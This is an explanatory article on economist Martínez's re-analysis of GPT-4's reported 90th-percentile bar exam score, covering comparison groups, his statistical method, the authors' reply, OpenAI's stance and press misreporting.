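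In the largest blind comparison with human experts, professors from 14 law schools wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind first-year contracts students ask, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions. The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). Knowing that a machine wrote an answer therefore cannot be the only reason experts rate AI work highly. However, these professors were judging newer models than GPT-4, and they were judging explanations for students rather than bar exam essays.

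## Which test-takers GPT-4 outscored

GPT-4's percentile depends on which test-takers it is compared with. According to Martínez's figures, a candidate with 300 points, two or three more than GPT-4, would outscore 90% of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. The same candidate would outscore 70% of those who took it in July 2018, 64% of first-time takers, and 48% of first-time takers who passed.

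### The February chart

Because the 90th-percentile claim had no named source, Martínez looked for percentile charts that were publicly available online. The most prominent came from Illinois. Until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, the state ran its own similar exam and published the percentile of each score. On the February 2019 chart, 290 points is at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so GPT-4's total closely fits the preprint's phrase "approaching the 90th percentile".

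A good fit does not prove that this was the chart, but Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) also identified February 2019 in Illinois as the researchers' benchmark, and Katz and Bommarito told the agency they had used pre-pandemic results. The choice may have been innocent. February 2019 was the last exam before Illinois switched, so anyone looking for the newest chart would have found that one.

Comparing GPT-4 with February test-takers was still a poor choice, because most of them have already failed the exam in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. Repeat takers also do much worse, with 35% passing in Illinois in February 2023, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median.

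The July group also includes repeat takers, who make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and score 16 points below first-time takers on the MBE alone. Martínez therefore made two further estimates, one for all first-time takers and one for those who passed, the closest available group to practising lawyers.

| Comparison group | A total of 300 | GPT-4's total (298) | GPT-4's MBE score (158) | GPT-4's written half (140) |
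| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, February 2019 | 90th | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 70th | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 64th | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 48th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez used OpenAI's total of 298.)

His paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed in the abstract and discussion, but at the 45th in the results. His table lists a score of 300 at the 48th percentile, so the 45th is the right figure for GPT-4's score of 298.

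### How Martínez calculated the ranks

No one publishes the scores of first-time takers, so Martínez reconstructed them. He assumed they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and standard deviation.

Martínez used NCBE data to find the mean MBE score for first-time takers, which was 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, he assumed the same mean there, for a mean of 287.6 on the whole exam.

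He worked out the standard deviation from New York, the state with the most candidates, using this formula:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations between them. The share of candidates who fail determines z. New York's pass mark is 266, which is 21.6 points below the mean. Martínez's results imply a standard deviation of about 35, which corresponds to a first-time pass rate of about 73%:

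σ = (266 − 287.6) / (−0.61) ≈ 35

GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 62% of people score below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That takes out 31% of first-time takers and leaves 69%. GPT-4 outscored the 31% who failed and another 31% who passed, so its rank among those who passed is:

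(0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45

He used the same method for each half of the exam, taking the standard deviation from the NCBE's published July MBE scores. His results imply a standard deviation of between 17 and 18 points.

### How reliable the estimates are

The estimate for first-time takers is robust. Martínez calculated the spread of scores from a national mean and New York's pass rate, and New York's candidates may not be typical. But GPT-4's score of 298 is so close to the mean that the spread has little effect on its percentile. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th. In an earlier version, Martínez estimated the spread from the July Illinois chart instead and got similar results.

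His standard deviation of 35 is probably slightly too high. If each half of the exam has a standard deviation of 17 or 18, the total score's can reach 35 only if candidates do almost equally well on both halves. If scores on the two halves were less closely related, it would be about 32. GPT-4 would then be at the 63rd percentile of first-time takers and the 47th of those who passed.

The normal distribution is a reasonable assumption for scores near the middle. Martínez points out that standardised tests are designed to produce this shape and that the NCBE's graphs of MBE scores roughly have it. A lopsided distribution would distort percentile estimates more at the extremes.

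The Illinois charts are for an exam similar but not identical to the UBE, but they can be checked against the national data. If 23% of July candidates are repeat takers who score 16 points lower on each half, the July mean should be about 280, close to the Illinois median of 282. With a standard deviation of 35, GPT-4 would be at about the 69th percentile of that group, compared with the 68th on the Illinois chart.

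The estimate for people who passed is weaker because it is more sensitive to the standard deviation. It ranges from the 50th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 to the 41st with a standard deviation of 40. It also leaves out everyone who passed on a later attempt. Those lawyers probably scored lower, so GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher among all lawyers.

Prompting also affects the ranks. GPT-4's MBE score was at the 64th percentile of first-time takers with Martínez's bare prompt and at the 87th with his fullest prompt.

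### The 15th percentile on the written half

The paper's most striking number, the rank of GPT-4's written score among people who passed, is also its least reliable. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone with fewer than 135 written points, half the passing score of 270. This method treats a candidate with 130 written points and 145 on the MBE as having failed, even though their total of 275 is a pass.

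He calls the assumption "implausible" himself, but argues that opposite errors on the two halves would balance out. That doesn't seem right, because both of GPT-4's ranks rise in a rough calculation that uses a correlation of 0.7 between the halves. Its written score moves from the 15th percentile of those who passed to about the 20th, which would still be poor, and its MBE score moves from the 69th percentile to the 70th.

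The bigger problem is the score of 140, which Martínez accepts for this part of his argument. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" calculates it as a simple proportion, but a real score would depend on how the other candidates did. In Susan Case's made-up example, where the human average is 4.0, a 4.2 would be at about the 65th percentile. If the human average were 4.5 with the same spread, a 4.2 would be at about the 28th. Nobody knows what those two graders would have given the average candidate, so GPT-4's essays could have been better or worse than average.

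Martínez considers only the possibility that the grades were too generous. He estimates that with nine fewer written points, GPT-4 would rank, on the written half alone, at the 31st percentile of July takers, the 24th of first-time takers, and below the 5th of those who passed. Nine points is about a quarter of a grade under the conversion used in "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam". GPT-4's total score would fall to 289, still slightly above the average for first-time takers.

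### The authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters, for a story published on 31 May 2023, that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic. They cited anecdotal evidence that law students had learned less during the pandemic, which would make later candidates easier to beat.

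Neither reason answers the objection about February. Discarding high essay scores might make the total conservative, but it doesn't make February candidates typical. The 90th percentile on the July 2018 chart is 320 points, so the pandemic would have had to lower July scores by about 22 points for GPT-4 to reach that percentile. That is more than the gap between the July and February medians. Martínez also took his mean for first-time takers from a 2022 NCBE publication, so his 62nd-percentile estimate probably does not depend on pre-pandemic candidates.

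The two sides did agree that the lack of regularly published score distributions makes any conversion difficult.

Katz and Bommarito promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version. In the main text of that version, Katz and colleagues give no overall percentile for GPT-4, mention only its "high MBE percentile" without a number, and do not discuss February and July candidates. They cite Martínez in a footnote. Judging by the order of the references, that footnote is almost certainly attached to the total scores, where the preprint had its footnote on percentiles.

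OpenAI does not appear to have revised its figure, which remains in the technical report. It describes the percentiles in its chart of exam results as conservative because it plots the lower end of each range. This accounts for exams on which many people get the same score, such as the Advanced Placement tests, but it does not correct for a comparison group of weak test-takers.

OpenAI declined to comment on the 90th-percentile claim for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). For *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson referred Live Science to the appendix of the technical report, which gives no source for the bar exam percentile.

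### How the press covered the correction

Reporters made new mistakes when covering Martínez's paper. Tech Brew gave the July ranks correctly but wrote that he had replicated "the 297 multiple-choice score", when 297 is the total for the whole exam.

Live Science mixed up the comparison groups. It put GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of first-time takers on the whole exam and the 15th on the essays. Those are Martínez's figures for people who passed (the 48th is from his abstract), and his estimates for first-time takers were the 62nd and the 42nd. Live Science also wrote that GPT-4 reached the top 10% only "when compared with repeat test takers", although a large minority of February candidates are first-time takers.

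Academic authors have been more careful. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of smaller models on MBE questions, accurately reports Martínez's results, which place GPT-4 in the 68th percentile among July takers and the 45th and 15th among qualified attorneys.

The original claim is still repeated. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* lists the score of 298 and puts GPT-4 "ahead of 90% of the humans that have taken the test". That is a broader claim than OpenAI made, since it seems to cover everyone who has ever taken the exam. Bucerius Law School had announced a different rank, the top 15%, based on the 75% multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is close to GPT-4's MBE rank among July takers.

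### What a rank among lawyers would mean

Even an accurate percentile would be a poor measure of legal skill. Martínez notes that the UBE tests general principles and not the law of any particular state, so a high score does not show that someone knows the law a client needs. He gives the 15th percentile so much weight because he considers the written tasks closer to lawyers' work than the multiple-choice questions. However, that percentile is based on the score with the least support.

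These objections also apply to people, but a person who passes the bar has usually spent three years in law school. Because GPT-4 lacks that background, its score is weaker evidence than a person's of abilities the exam doesn't test.

Human candidates also gain little from a high score, because they only need to pass, whereas every extra point on the LSAT helps a law school applicant. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez, at a New York State Bar Association course, compared bar candidates to someone who must run a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and may not train to run it any faster, even if they could. Candidates cannot aim for exactly 270, so most presumably study for some margin of safety. Still, the ranks compare GPT-4 with people who had little reason to get the highest score they could.

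GPT-4 could also draw on what it had learned from its training text, whereas people take the exam without books. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, argues that nobody can judge the result without knowing the training data, and that one must assume GPT-4 had potentially seen every earlier bar question and its answer. That assumption is too strong for the essay questions, which were newer than most of the training data. But a person and a model with the same score may not do equally well on an unfamiliar problem.

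Martínez worries mainly that an inflated percentile could lead lawyers, judges and people representing themselves to trust GPT-4 with work it cannot do, and law students to stop developing skills they think a machine has already mastered. He also argues that accurate measurements matter for AI safety, because the public and decision-makers need them to recognise real warning signs and avoid false alarm or false reassurance. This case supports his demand for transparency well, because OpenAI could have shown readers that the comparison was with February candidates by adding one line naming the chart and the month of the exam.

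He also suggests that his results might give lawyers "at least a mild temporary sense of relief", since most people who passed wrote better answers than GPT-4. A year after his paper appeared, however, OpenAI's o3 was earning A+ grades on law school exams in Maryland.

Martínez accepts that GPT-4 was a great advance on GPT-3.5. By his estimates, the older model was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, below the 10th that OpenAI had reported. He puts the improvement at 60 percentile points instead of 80, but from a lower starting point. He calls it impressive, and arguably no less so than the jump OpenAI announced.
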